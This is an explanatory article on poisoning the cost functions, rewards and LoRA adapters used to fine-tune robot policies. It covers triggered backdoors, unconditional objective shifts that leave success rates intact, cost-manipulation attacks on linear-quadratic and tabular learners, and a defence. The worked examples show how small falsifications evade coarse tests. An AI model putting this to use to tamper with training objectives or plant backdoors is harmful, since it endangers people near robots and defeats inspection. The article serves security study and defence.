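# Cost-function and adapter poisoning in the fine-tuning of robot policies

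## How robot policies are adapted and where their objectives come from

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot senses, and often an instruction, into actions. To teach a robot a new task, most users start with a large pretrained policy, the base model, keep its weights fixed, and train a small set of added weights called an adapter. Demonstrations, a reward or a cost function guide that training. A cost function scores how bad a state or action is, and a reward is the same thing with the sign reversed. Poisoning means tampering with the data, the cost signal or the weights that go into a policy. Poisoning the cost function or the adapter at this stage can change the robot's objective, sometimes while it still completes its ordinary tasks as often as before.

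Control theorists have studied falsified costs, and reinforcement-learning researchers have studied poisoned rewards. Two newer bodies of research cover tampering with large robot policies and with language-model adapters. No published study appears to combine a poisoned cost, a robot adapter and a test for problems when one adapter replaces another. Conclusions about poisoned robot adapters therefore depend largely on whether results from one kind of system apply to another.

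### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (He, Sun et al., 2026) also includes the robot's joint and gripper state among the inputs and defines the output as a sequence of actions.

*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open seven-billion-parameter model of the same name, and much of the later work on adapting VLAs starts from it. Two vision encoders turn the camera image into features, a small network projects those features into the input space of the language model Llama 2, and Llama 2 outputs the action as seven numbers per step. The developers divided the usual range of each number into 256 bins and replaced rarely used tokens in the vocabulary with these bins. An action is therefore a short string of tokens, and training is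 next-token prediction, as it is for text. This similarity is the main reason findings about language-model adapters are relevant to robots. It is weaker for newer VLAs such as π0.5 and GR00T, which attach a separate module, often called the action expert, that produces continuous motions.

The developers trained OpenVLA on 970,000 recorded robot runs and put the weights on Hugging Face, a public repository of models. On release, the model typically succeeded in fewer than 90% of trials on the tasks they tried. Users are expected to adapt it to a new robot or a new kitchen.

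### Imitation and reinforcement

Adaptation runs along one of two lines. In imitation, a person or a planning program supplies demonstrations, which are recorded runs of observations and actions, and training pushes the policy's output towards the recorded action. Write $\theta_0$ for the fixed base weights, $\phi$ for the adapter and $D$ for the demonstrations, where each observation $o_t$ comes with an instruction $l$ and an action $a_t$. Training looks for

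$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(o_t,\,l,\,a_t)\sim D}\left[\ell\big(\pi_{\theta_0+\phi}(o_t,l),\,a_t\big)\right]$$

where $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. The exact form of $\ell$ depends on the model. OpenVLA uses cross-entropy over its action tokens, while *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives a version that compares a whole chunk of consecutive actions at once.

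This formula contains no cost function. The loss $\ell$ compares two actions and does not measure what happens to the objects on the table. An imitating policy gets its objective indirectly, from whatever the demonstrator was trying to do. A falsified cost can still affect the policy if the demonstrator was a program that minimises a cost, as motion planners usually do, or another policy trained on one.

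In reinforcement learning the policy acts, a rule scores the outcome, and training makes well-scored actions more likely. Over a run of $H$ steps, with $s_t$ the state of the robot and its surroundings, the objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\ J_c(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta_0+\phi}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad c=-r$$

and here the cost $c$ is the whole objective. In the common algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) it reaches the weights through one quantity, the advantage, which estimates how much better a run went after a given action than the policy's average would suggest. A positive advantage makes the action more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. Tampering with the cost changes the size or the sign of that push. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared PPO with two other methods for fine-tuning OpenVLA, and the scoring signal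 enters those elsewhere: GRPO ranks rollouts (complete runs of a policy on a task) against others in the same group, and DPO learns from preferences between alternatives.

The combination of most interest here is reinforcement learning that trains only an adapter. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze a version of OpenVLA, added an adapter that started at zero, and trained the adapter with PPO on a sparse reward in simulation. In this set-up, the reward changes only the adapter and an auxiliary value estimate, which is used in training but not needed to run the robot.

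How could a changed cost leave the success rate alone? Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, replace the reward with a goal predicate $g(s)$, which equals 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. If a run stops at the first success and nobody discounts later steps, the return of a run is 1 or 0, and the expected return is simply the success rate. Every policy with the same success rate then ties. Now let someone replace $c$ with $c+\delta$. Training minimises

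$$J_{c+\delta}(\phi)=J_c(\phi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta_0+\phi}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\delta(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

and among the tied policies the added term alone decides. It might favour a route that passes close to a person, or a harder grip. In principle $\delta$ can be very small. In practice the noise of training puts a floor under it, and a discount factor already breaks some ties in favour of speed. But the sparser the honest objective, the more room it leaves.

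### LoRA and its arithmetic

The commonest adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed for language models. A neural network consists largely of weight matrices that multiply their input. For a pretrained matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA leaves $W_0$ untouched and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k},\quad r\ll\min(d,k)$$

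The number $r$ is the rank. The layer passes an input $x$ through both branches and adds the results, $W_0x + BAx$, usually with a constant scaling factor on the second term. Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. Anything $BA$ contains after training therefore came from the training signal or from someone who edited the file.

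Full fine-tuning of one matrix trains $d\times k$ weights, and LoRA trains $r(d+k)$. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 32:

$$4096\times4096 = 16{,}777{,}216,\qquad 32\times(4096+4096)=262{,}144$$

That is about 1.6% of the original, close to the shares measured for whole robot models. *OpenVLA* reports 97.6 million trained weights out of 7.19 billion, or 1.4%, for rank-32 adapters on every linear layer. *SymVD* (2026) reports 1.45% for a similar set-up. There, the adapted OpenVLA then serves as a teacher for a separate reinforcement-learning agent, so one adapter affects two policies.

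In that test, on a real tabletop arm, the small rank-32 adapter performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning, succeeding in 68.2% of trials against 69.7%. However, each method had only 33 rollouts, and each figure has a standard error of about seven points. Doubling the rank made no difference. Success fell much further when fine-tuning was limited to parts of the model, to 47.0% with the vision encoder frozen and to 30.3% when only the last layer and the token embeddings were trained.

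*VLAFlow* (2026) found the same pattern on a newer model with a separate action expert. Adapters in the action expert alone reached 78.6% average success in simulation, even at rank 512 with 104 million trained weights. Adapters on the vision-language side reached 96.2% with fewer than half as many trained weights, and adapters on both sides reached 97.8%. A good adapter for these models therefore modifies the layers that represent objects and instructions. A tampered adapter in those layers could alter how the robot interprets a scene as well as how it moves.

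### Swapping adapters and storing libraries of them

Since the base weights never change, one base model can serve many tasks. Hu and colleagues describe switching tasks by subtracting $BA$ to recover $W_0$ and then adding another task's $B'A'$. Replacing one task's adapter with another's on the same base model is called an adapter swap. An operator can also merge an adapter by adding it to the base weights and storing the sum. Merging saves a little time on each computation but makes it harder to handle requests for several tasks together.

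In *ROBOBRIDGE*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built a robot system that swaps adapters in the middle of a job. They used a general-purpose language model as the planner, which breaks the instruction into primitive skills such as MOVE, GRIP and ROTATE. Each skill can have its own LoRA adapter, trained only on the parts of the demonstrations that show that skill. When the plan moves on to the next skill, the controller loads the matching adapter without reloading the base model. If there is no matching adapter, it uses an average of all the registered ones. The policy then runs as $f_{\theta+\Delta\theta_k}$, where $\Delta\theta_k$ is the adapter for skill $k$, until a monitor or the plan ends the step. A single pick-and-place job can involve several swaps.

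During MOVE, Yoon and colleagues' controller holds the gripper fixed, and during GRIP it holds the arm still and passes on only the gripper command. They do not present this as a security measure, but it means that a tampered GRIP adapter could drop or crush an object but could not swing the arm. The monitor compares the camera view with the expected progress of the plan several times a second and stops the robot when it detects a failure, but it would presumably not stop a robot that reaches the expected result by a different route.

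Yoon and colleagues trained two adapters, MOVE and GRIP, on the base model GR00T-N1.5. Using the full system with the policy raised average success from 35.5% to 39.7% on the LIBERO benchmark. On RoboCasa, a harder set of simulated kitchen tasks, success rose from 3.7% to 7.5% across three base models. Skill-level swapping therefore works as a design but is not yet reliable. The full system also adds planning, monitoring and recovery, so these results do not isolate the effect of swapping.

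Others keep a library with one adapter per task. In *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyngset, Raanaas and colleagues (2026) trained a base policy in simulation to pick up a small cylinder and place it elsewhere, then used PPO to train LoRA adapters for six other tasks, including hammering, opening a drawer and throwing a basketball through a hoop. The base policy is tiny by VLA standards, with 675,609 trainable parameters, and its input is 39 numbers describing the scene instead of camera images. It takes up 2.7 MB, and each rank-8 adapter takes up 135 KB.

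| Policies in the library | Separate full copies | One base plus adapters | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 MB | 2.8 MB | 48% |
| 5 | 13.5 MB | 3.4 MB | 75% |
| 10 | 27.1 MB | 4.1 MB | 85% |
| 50 | 135.5 MB | 9.5 MB | 93% |

For ten policies, using 4.1 MB instead of 27.1 MB is a saving of 85%, which matches the paper's conclusion, although one sentence in the paper gives 92%. A supervising policy is meant to pick the right specialist from the library. Lyngset and colleagues trained the specialists but left the supervisor for others.

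Their results on rank show that even a small adapter can change which task a policy performs. They trained each configuration 100 times, and rank 1 was consistently enough for four of the six tasks. A rank-1 adapter has 4,082 trained parameters, which was enough to turn a policy for placing cylinders into one for hammering. The two harder tasks needed ranks of roughly 2 to 8. Large VLAs may need higher ranks. *PhaseLoRA* (Guo, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports 38.3% success on LIBERO for a standard LoRA adapter and 56.7% for one of higher rank. Even so, limiting an adapter's size offers little protection, because an adapter that can teach a new task can, on the face of it, also carry a changed preference.

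Adapters are also not always swapped one for one. He and colleagues keep two loaded at once, one that learns quickly from the newest task and one that changes slowly and retains older skills. A gate computed from the current input blends them. A tampered slow adapter would therefore contribute to nearly every action, and there would be no swap at which to check it.

### The LIBERO benchmark

Many of the attack and defence results on VLAs come from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liu and colleagues released it to study how robots learn one task after another, and VLA researchers now use it as a general test. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing at a time. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must tell two identical bowls apart by their location. LIBERO-Object changes the object to pick up, and LIBERO-Goal keeps the scene and changes what to do in it. The remaining 100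 tasks combine these variations. Ten of them are long sequences, known as LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10, and most papers report the average over these ten and the three suites above.

Each LIBERO task comes with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm. A list of conditions defines success, for example that the bowl is on the plate or the drawer is open, and the simulator ends the run once all of them hold. Nothing else is scored, so a run that drags the bowl past a glass at high speed counts the same as a careful one if the bowl reaches the plate. This makes it easy to count successes, but without extra measurements LIBERO is poorly suited to detecting a change in a policy's preferences.

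Scores also vary widely between studies. Yoon and colleagues' policy averaged 4.7% on LIBERO-Object without their wrapper, while the best adapters in *VLAFlow* averaged 97.8% across all four LIBERO suites. The studies use different base models and training budgets and put adapters on different layers, so a LIBERO score is informative only when compared with a baseline from the same study.

### Who supplies each part

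A team that adapts a robot policy seldom makes all the parts itself. OpenVLA, for example, is built on Llama 2 and two vision encoders, whose makers published the weights but not the training data. Its robot data come from the Open X-Embodiment collection, which pools more than 70 datasets from different laboratories. OpenVLA's developers filtered that collection for consistent formats and a good mix of robots and scenes.

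Sometimes one supplier provides several parts. For the PPO experiment described above, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* took the simulated tasks, the reward, the training code and the partly trained base model from a single public package, RL4VLA. The reward may also come from a trained model instead of a hand-written rule, which adds another download. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses such a model, fitted with LoRA adapters, in place of the true reward. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai offer a growing number of finished adapters, mostly for language and image models so far.

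| Part | Usual supplier | What tampering would change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A laboratory that publishes weights | Every adapted policy built on it; an adapter swap leaves the change in place |
| Demonstrations | Human operators, pooled datasets, motion planners | The actions that an imitating policy copies |
| Simulator and task code | Benchmark maintainers | What counts as success, in training and often in testing too |
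| Cost function or reward model | The team itself, a benchmark package, or a model publisher | What reinforcement learning optimises |
| Adapter file | A colleague, a contractor or a public repository | The policy's weights directly, whatever the data and the cost were |

Adaptation uses little data, which helps an attacker. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples or steps that have been tampered with. If a task has 50 demonstrations, one bad demonstration is 2% of the data. In *Efficient Continual Adaptation of Pretrained Robotic Policy with Online Meta-Learned Adapters*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) train each adapter on 20 demonstrations, so one is 5%. Their method also prepares each new adapter on data from earlier tasks, so one bad demonstration could influence adapters for later tasks.

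### Triggered and unconditional changes

A shifted objective can take two forms. The first is a triggered change, in which the policy behaves normally until a particular object, word or state appears, and then does something else. The planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and whatever sets it off is the trigger. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases in which researchers fine-tuned a robot's language-model planner to produce harmful plans in response to harmless-looking commands or objects in view. Unlike a VLA, which outputs robot actions directly, these planners write plans in words or code and leave the motion to other software.

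An unconditional change shifts the policy's objective at all times, so there is no trigger to find. The robot might always choose the route nearest to people, or always handle one brand of package more roughly. A cost function altered in every state tends to produce an unconditional change, but one altered only in certain states can train a backdoor, as poisoned demonstrations can.

Detecting a backdoor requires different evidence from detecting an unconditional change. Ordinary trials of a policy with a backdoor may reveal nothing, however closely anyone watches, because the trigger is missing. An unconditional change appears in every ordinary trial, but a count of successes does not register it, so an inspector has to measure paths, forces, speeds, or which objects the arm approaches. If the change is in an adapter, it is present whenever that adapter is loaded, but not otherwise. In a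 system like RoboBRIDGE, a shift in the GRIP adapter shows only during grasps, so someone watching the whole job could mistake grasping for the trigger.

Both forms matter most when ordinary performance stays intact. The clean success rate, the share of ordinary trials without a trigger in which the robot completes its task, gives a way to state that condition. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that the same base model, data and settings produce without tampering, $\tilde\pi$ the tampered policy and $p$ the clean success rate. Performance is intact if

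$$p(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ p(\pi_0)-\varepsilon$$

for some small margin $\varepsilon$. For backdoors, researchers report a second number beside it, the attack success rate: the share of triggered trials in which the planted behaviour occurs. An unconditional change has no triggered trials, so a study of one has to define its own measure of how far behaviour has moved.

No agreed value for $\varepsilon$ exists, and small test runs cannot support a strict one. In the OpenVLA comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning, each success rate has a standard error of about seven points, so the difference between them has a standard error of roughly ten. With 33 rollouts per policy, the comparison could not have distinguished an untouched policy from one that had lost five points. At a success rate of 95%, reducing the standard error of the difference to one point takes about 950 rollouts of each policy.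 That many rollouts are feasible in a simulator, but running them on a physical arm for every incoming adapter is a great deal of work.

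## Falsified cost functions in control and reinforcement learning

Control theory offers a very simple case in which a falsified cost moves a robot's goal and an ordinary test still passes. A robot on a line stands at position $x$ and moves by $u$ at each step, so its next position is $x'=x+u$. Each step costs $x^2+u^2$, which penalises distance from 0 and large movements. The robot minimises the sum over all future steps. Suppose the lowest total cost from position $x$ is $Px^2$ for some number $P$. Then

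$$Px^2=\min_u\left[x^2+u^2+P(x+u)^2\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u=-\frac{P}{1+P}x$. Putting that back into the equation gives $P^2=P+1$, so $P\approx1.618$ and $u\approx-0.618x$, where $-0.618$ is the feedback gain. At each step the robot covers about 62% of the remaining distance, and it comes to rest at 0.

Now someone adds the term $-0.2x$ to the cost. Completing the square gives

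$$x^2-0.2x+u^2=(x-0.1)^2+u^2-0.01$$

The constant $-0.01$ is the same whatever the robot does, so it has no effect on the choice of $u$. What remains is the original problem with its target moved from 0 to 0.1, and the best policy becomes

$$u=-0.618(x-0.1)=-0.618x+0.0618$$

The gain has not changed, but the robot now rests at 0.1. A test that accepts any final error under 0.15 passes both this robot and the one with the unfalsified cost function.

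An engineer who pushes this robot off its resting point will see it return at the usual rate, because the gain alone sets that rate. Timing how long the robot takes to come within tolerance reveals the falsification only from one side. Starting from 1, the honest robot takes two steps and the falsified one takes four, but starting from −1 both take two. Adding $-2bx$ to the cost moves the resting point to $b$, and any $b$ between −0.15 and 0.15, the tolerance of the test, passes. Unlike the sparse rewards discussed earlier, under which many policies tie, the honest cost has a single best policy. The falsified robot does worse by that cost, incurring 0.01 per step at rest, but the test is too coarse to detect the difference.

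### Linear-quadratic control

Control engineers call problems of this kind linear-quadratic. In the general version the state $x$ is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and the next state is a linear function of state and action plus some noise. The cost is

$$c(x,u)=x^\top Dx+d^\top x+r+u^\top Eu$$

where $D$ weights errors in the state, $E$ weights effort, $d$ holds linear terms like the $-0.2$ above, and $r$ is a constant. The best policy always has the form $u=Kx+k$. The gain $K$ depends on $D$ and $E$ but not on $d$, so a change in $d$ alone moves only the constant $k$, as in the example.

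Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*, studied a robot that learns such a policy from data. Their batch learner receives a fixed record of states, actions, costs and next states. It estimates the dynamics from the states and actions, fits $D$, $E$, $d$ and $r$ to the recorded costs by least squares, and computes the best policy for those estimates. The attacker can alter only the recorded costs. Huang and Zhu also required the falsified costs to be the exact values of some quadratic function. This makes the tampering harder to detect, because the learner's fit leaves no unexplained errors.

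The attacker picks a target policy and looks for the smallest falsification that makes this policy optimal. The equations that link a cost to its best policy are nonlinear when the gain is unknown, but the attacker fixes $K$ and $k$ in advance, which makes the equations linear in the cost parameters. The search is then a convex problem that standard software can solve to the global optimum.

### The vehicle experiment

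Huang and Zhu tested this on a simulated vehicle whose state consists of three position and three velocity values. Under the unfalsified cost, the vehicle settles at the origin. The target policy keeps the same gain and changes only $k$, so that the vehicle comes to rest at (1, 0, −1), which they label dangerous. The learner trained on 400 recorded steps of random driving. From the falsified record, it learned the same gain as from the clean one, to four decimal places, and a $k$ of (0.58, −0.04, −0.53), close to the target of (0.53, 0, −0.53).

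The falsification amounted to 2.296% of the cost data, measured as the length of the vector of changes divided by the length of the vector of true costs. The poisoning rate, meaning the share of samples altered, was close to 100%, because the attacker changed costs throughout the record, typically by about 0.11 on a cost of about 4.8.

A second learner updated its policy online from costs that arrived one at a time. For this attack, Huang and Zhu first computed the smallest change to $D$, $E$ and $d$ themselves. The optimisation found a change of total size 1.81, whereas moving the target with a linear term alone, as in the one-dimensional example, would need a change of size 2.83. The smaller change weakened the penalties along the line towards the dangerous point, from 1 to 0.43 for position and from 0.5 to 0.08 for effort, so that a linear term of size 0.31 was enough. An auditor who looked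 only for a linear term would find a small one and could miss the larger changes elsewhere. The online learner also drifted to the target over 22 policy updates.

In both cases the attack is hard to see in the cost data but obvious in the behaviour. The vehicle should stop at the origin but stops 1.4 units away, so it would fail a test of whether it reaches the origin unless the tolerance were very wide. Huang and Zhu did not try to preserve a success rate. Their method could serve an attacker who does, since a smaller shift of the resting point needs a smaller falsification, but they did not run that experiment.

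### Limits on what a falsified cost can teach

How much can a small falsification do? Writing $*$ for the honest quantities and $\dagger$ for the falsified ones, Huang and Zhu proved that

$$\|K^\dagger-K^*\|\le c_1\|D^\dagger-D^*\|+c_2\|E^\dagger-E^*\|$$

with a similar bound for $k$ that also includes the change in $d$. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the vehicle and the honest cost, and they grow when the honest controller settles slowly. In the one-dimensional example the relation for $k$ is exact: a linear coefficient of 0.2 moves the constant by 0.0618, and half the coefficient moves it by half as much.

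The bound offers some reassurance about accidental errors in a cost function, and it means that an attacker who wants a given change in policy has to falsify the cost by at least a proportional amount. But it holds only for small falsifications. It doesn't cover the attack on the online learner, which changed the effort weights by 0.42, because the proof allows a change of at most 0.25 in that problem. The bound also doesn't give a safe level of falsification, since even a very small linear term shifts the policy slightly if it affects the controls.

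An attacker cannot produce every policy by falsifying the cost. For the robot on the line, a cost of the form $qx^2+eu^2$ with positive weights always leads to a gain between −1 and 0, but the robot is stable for any gain between −2 and 0. With a gain of −1.5, for instance, it overshoots the target and swings from side to side, each swing half as large as the last. No cost of this form, true or falsified, makes that policy optimal.

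Huang and Zhu's general theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a stabilising policy $(K,k)$ to be optimal for at least one quadratic cost. It builds on the work of Rudolf Kalman, who first asked which controllers are optimal for some cost, and of later authors who extended his answer. An attacker can check these conditions before attempting an attack. If they fail, no falsified quadratic cost will make the policy optimal.

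These conditions restrict only the gain. If $K$ satisfies them, the attacker can obtain any $k$ by choosing $d$. The honest gain always satisfies them, since the honest cost produced it. So although the theorem limits how a poisoned robot can move, an attacker who leaves the gain alone can still move the resting point to any position the robot can hold.

### Recorded rewards and tables

In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) compared quadratic costs, which have few parameters, with rewards that can take any value in any state. Their tabular learner works with a finite list of states and actions. It counts how often each action led to each next state, averages the recorded rewards for each state and action, and solves for the best policy. The attacker again changes only the rewards.

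In the tabular case, an attacker can falsify the rewards to make any chosen policy the unique best one, as long as each action appears at least once in each state of the data. The attacker can choose a separate reward for every state and action, which is enough to set each action's estimated long-run value at will. In linear-quadratic control, the same authors ran into the restriction above and avoided it by deriving their target policy from a cost function they wrote themselves. A more expressive cost function lets an attacker induce a wider range of policies. The costs used to fine-tune large robot policies are arbitrary computer code, so they are probably closer in expressiveness to tabular rewards than to a quadratic cost.

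Ma and colleagues also bounded the price of the attack. Let $\Delta$ measure how much worse the target action is than the best alternative in the worst state, plus a safety margin that the attacker chooses. With discount factor $\gamma$, the fraction of the previous step's weight that each later step keeps, the largest change to any single reward in the cheapest attack lies between

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\Delta\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12(1+\gamma)\Delta$$

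At $\gamma=0.9$ this range runs from $0.05\Delta$ to $0.95\Delta$, so it gives only a rough estimate of how much the attacker must falsify the costs. Still, an attacker whose target policy is nearly as good as the honest one needs to change them only a little, and hardly at all when the two are tied or almost tied.

Their experiments include the spread-out attacks described below, which change many entries, and sparse attacks, which concentrate the change on few entries. The size of a spread-out attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the size of a sparse attack is the sum of their absolute values.

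| Experiment | Entries changed | Change relative to the clean data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Zhu, six-number vehicle | Throughout the record of 400 | 2.3% | Rests at (1, 0, −1) instead of the origin |
| Ma and colleagues, four-number vehicle, spread out | Throughout the record of 400 | 0.65% | Rests near (0, 1) instead of the origin |
| The same vehicle, sparse | 10 of 400 | 0.26% | As above |
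| Ma and colleagues, grid with costly cells, sparse | 1 | 3.1% | Takes a short route through costly cells |
| Ma and colleagues, grid with two goals, sparse | 12 of 124 | 0.9% | Goes to the farther goal |
| Ma and colleagues, two states | 4 of 4 | 141% | Always moves instead of always staying |

In the grid with penalty cells, changing a single number redirected the whole route. Ma and colleagues' optimisation raised the reward for one action in the goal cell by 3.27, and the learner could collect that reward again at every later step. The benefit of arriving early then outweighed two penalties of −10 along the way. The altered entry is far from the cells where the behaviour changed, so a reviewer who inspected the rewards along the new route would find them unchanged.

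The two-state case shows that small falsifications are not always enough. Staying earns a reward of 1 and moving earns 0, and the attacker wants moving to be the better choice every time, by a clear margin. The optimal attack swaps the two rewards, a change larger in size than the original rewards.

The sparse vehicle attack poisons only 2.5% of the samples, far less than Huang and Zhu's attack, but its changes are less well disguised. The true costs in these simulations follow a quadratic function exactly, so ten altered values that do not fit that function should stand out as errors when anyone fits the remaining 390. An attacker can alter few samples or keep all the samples consistent with one another, but doing both looks difficult when the true cost has a known, simple form.

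### Learning while the costs are false

A batch learner sees its data once. Q-learning, a standard method, instead keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, which estimates the total future cost of taking that action and acting well afterwards. It corrects one entry after each step. In *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020), the attacker falsifies the costs while this goes on, in such a way that the same state and action always receive the same false cost. The authors call such attacks stealthy. (In deep learning, other researchers have studied rewards that are false only when a trigger is present.)

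With consistent and bounded falsification, Q-learning still converges, so the learning curve gives no warning. If $g$ is the honest cost, $\tilde g$ the falsified one, and $Q^*$ and $\tilde Q^*$ the tables to which the learner converges under each, then

$$\|\tilde Q^*-Q^*\|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\|\tilde g-g\|$$

Falsifying the costs changes each entry in the Q-table by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change to any cost. This factor is 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma=0.99$, so the guarantee is weaker for learners that look further ahead. Even a small falsification can change the policy, which chooses the action with the lowest entry in each row, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly equal entries.

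Huang and Zhu show that any falsification smaller than $(1-\gamma)\rho$ is certain to fail, where $\rho$ is the distance from the honest table to the nearest table that implies the attacker's policy. This protection is stronger than any in the linear-quadratic case, where the actions vary continuously and every small shift in the cost can produce a small shift in the policy. But the threshold shrinks to zero as the alternatives approach a tie, so an attacker who chooses among policies that tie under a sparse success reward faces no threshold.

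They also give the exact condition for success. Let $J(i)$ be the falsified total cost of following the attacker's policy from state $i$, and $p_{ij}(u)$ the probability of reaching state $j$ after action $u$. The learner adopts the attacker's policy if and only if

$$\tilde g(i,u)+\gamma\sum_j p_{ij}(u)\,J(j)>J(i)$$

for every state $i$ and every action $u$ other than the attacker's choice. In words, a single departure from the attacker's policy must always look more expensive than staying with it. The condition can sometimes hold even when the attacker controls the costs in only some states. Huang and Zhu derive a test for this that uses only the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Where it is met, the attacker can succeed whatever the true costs are, given large enough changes.

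Their own simulation used a simpler task, estimating the long-run cost of a fixed policy on a chain of 20 states. When they changed the cost of the last state from 1 to 20, the estimates for many other states moved far from their true values. PPO, the algorithm in the adapter experiment described earlier, also relies on an estimate of long-run reward. A false cost for some states could therefore affect PPO's updates for others, although nobody measured this effect in these studies.

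### Attacks that adapt to the learner

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the consistency requirement. Their attacker sees a Q-learner's table during learning and can change each reward by up to a fixed amount, $\Delta$. They found that below one threshold for $\Delta$ the learner always ends up with the policy it would have learned from the true rewards, and that above a second, higher threshold an attacker can always impose the target policy. Both thresholds are proportional to the gaps between the values of good and bad actions.

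In the two-state example above, the gap between staying and moving is 1 without falsification and the discount factor is 0.9, so the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.95. If an attacker uses a fixed falsification that changes the reward for staying to $1-\Delta$ and the reward for moving to $\Delta$, the learner switches once $\Delta$ exceeds 0.5. The guarantees are correct but leave a wide range between the two thresholds. On this basis, Zhang and colleagues suggest defending against falsification by designing rewards with large gaps between the best action and the rest. Sparse success rewards produce small gaps instead.

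Zhang and colleagues' main result is about how quickly the attacks work, measured by the number of rounds in which the learner's table does not yet imply the target policy. For an attack that ignores the learner's progress, their upper bound on this number grows exponentially with the number of states, because the learner explores by occasionally acting at random and may need that long to visit every state. They point to examples in which exploration really is that slow. The adaptive attack uses the rewards to lead the learner towards the states that matter to the attacker, and its number of rounds grows only polynomially.

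This speed has conditions. The attacker must see the learner's table at every step and must be free to make changes as large as the method requires. The number of target states, $k$, must also stay small, because the bound contains the factor

$$\left(\frac{|A|}{\varepsilon}\right)^k$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ the share of random moves. With four actions and 10% random moves, each further target state multiplies that part of the bound by 40. The method suits an attacker who wants odd behaviour in a few situations more than one who wants a general shift in preferences. It also leaves evidence that a consistent attack avoids: the same action in the same state earns different rewards at different times, which a complete reward log would show if the honest reward is fixed.

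### From small models to robot policies

All of this theory assumes that the attacker knows a lot. Ma and colleagues' attacker knows the training data and how the learner uses them, including the learner's exact estimate of the dynamics. Huang and Zhu's batch attacker needs only the data and estimates the dynamics from them, but the attacker who deceives their online learner knows the system itself. Such knowledge is easier to get when robot policies learn in simulation, because an attacker can often download the same simulator, task code and base model as the victim. An attacker also needs much of this knowledge only to find the *smallest* falsification or to be certain of the result. An attacker content with a term like $-0.2x$ needs only a rough idea of what the robot does near its target.

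Write access to the costs is a stricter requirement, and whether a small change hides the tampering depends on the form the cost takes. In these studies the attacker edits numbers in a record or on a communication line, where a small change is hard to see. In simulated fine-tuning, the cost is usually a few lines of code that compute a score at every step. An attacker who edits that code can falsify the scores consistently without any optimisation, but a person reading it can see an extra term just as easily when its coefficient is small. The 2.3% figure therefore has little bearing on whether a code review would catch the tampering. It is more relevant when the reward comes from logged data or a trained model, where there is no readable formula to check.

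The greatest uncertainty is about scale. The vehicle policy consists of 21 numbers, and the learner computes the exact optimum for the cost it has inferred. An adapter for OpenVLA has tens of millions of weights, PPO improves it using noisy estimates from a limited number of runs, and training stops long before any optimum. A weak term in the cost may be lost in that noise. It could also have more effect than the theory suggests, because the base model is already more likely to do the task in some ways than others, and a small change in the cost might be enough to shift it to a different one. The linear-quadratic and tabular results establish that a falsified cost can redirect a learner that optimises well, but they do not show how large the falsification would need to be for a fine-tuned VLA.

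### A defence based on the attacker's economy

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) develops a defence for learners with a finite set of states and actions. It relies on the attacker changing the rewards as little as possible while making the target policy outperform the others by a certain margin. Such an attacker stops as soon as that margin is reached, so policies that score exactly that margin below the apparent best are suspicious.

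For example, a robot may have to choose between route A, which truly earns 10, and route B, which truly earns 8. An attacker wants the robot to take B and to see it ahead by 1. The smallest change that does this, measured by summed squares, lowers A to 8.5 and raises B to 9.5. A naive learner picks B and earns 8. A learner that knows the attacker's margin can infer that the true values are $8.5+a$ and $9.5-a$ for some unknown $a\ge0$. If it chooses each route half the time, it earns 9 on average whatever $a$ is. Choosing B more often could turn out arbitrarily badly if $a$ is large, and choosing A more often lowers the average it can guarantee below 9.

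For larger problems, the defender uses optimisation to find the policy with the best worst case over all the true rewards that could have led to the observed ones. This policy is guaranteed to earn at least as much under the true rewards as it appears to earn under the poisoned ones. Banihashem and colleagues also bound how much worse the policy can be than the attacker's target when judged by the true rewards. The defence does not recover the honest optimum, which was 10 in the example. It can also reduce the reward earned when no attack took place: a learner that suspects two honest values of 8.5 and 9.5 loses half a point.

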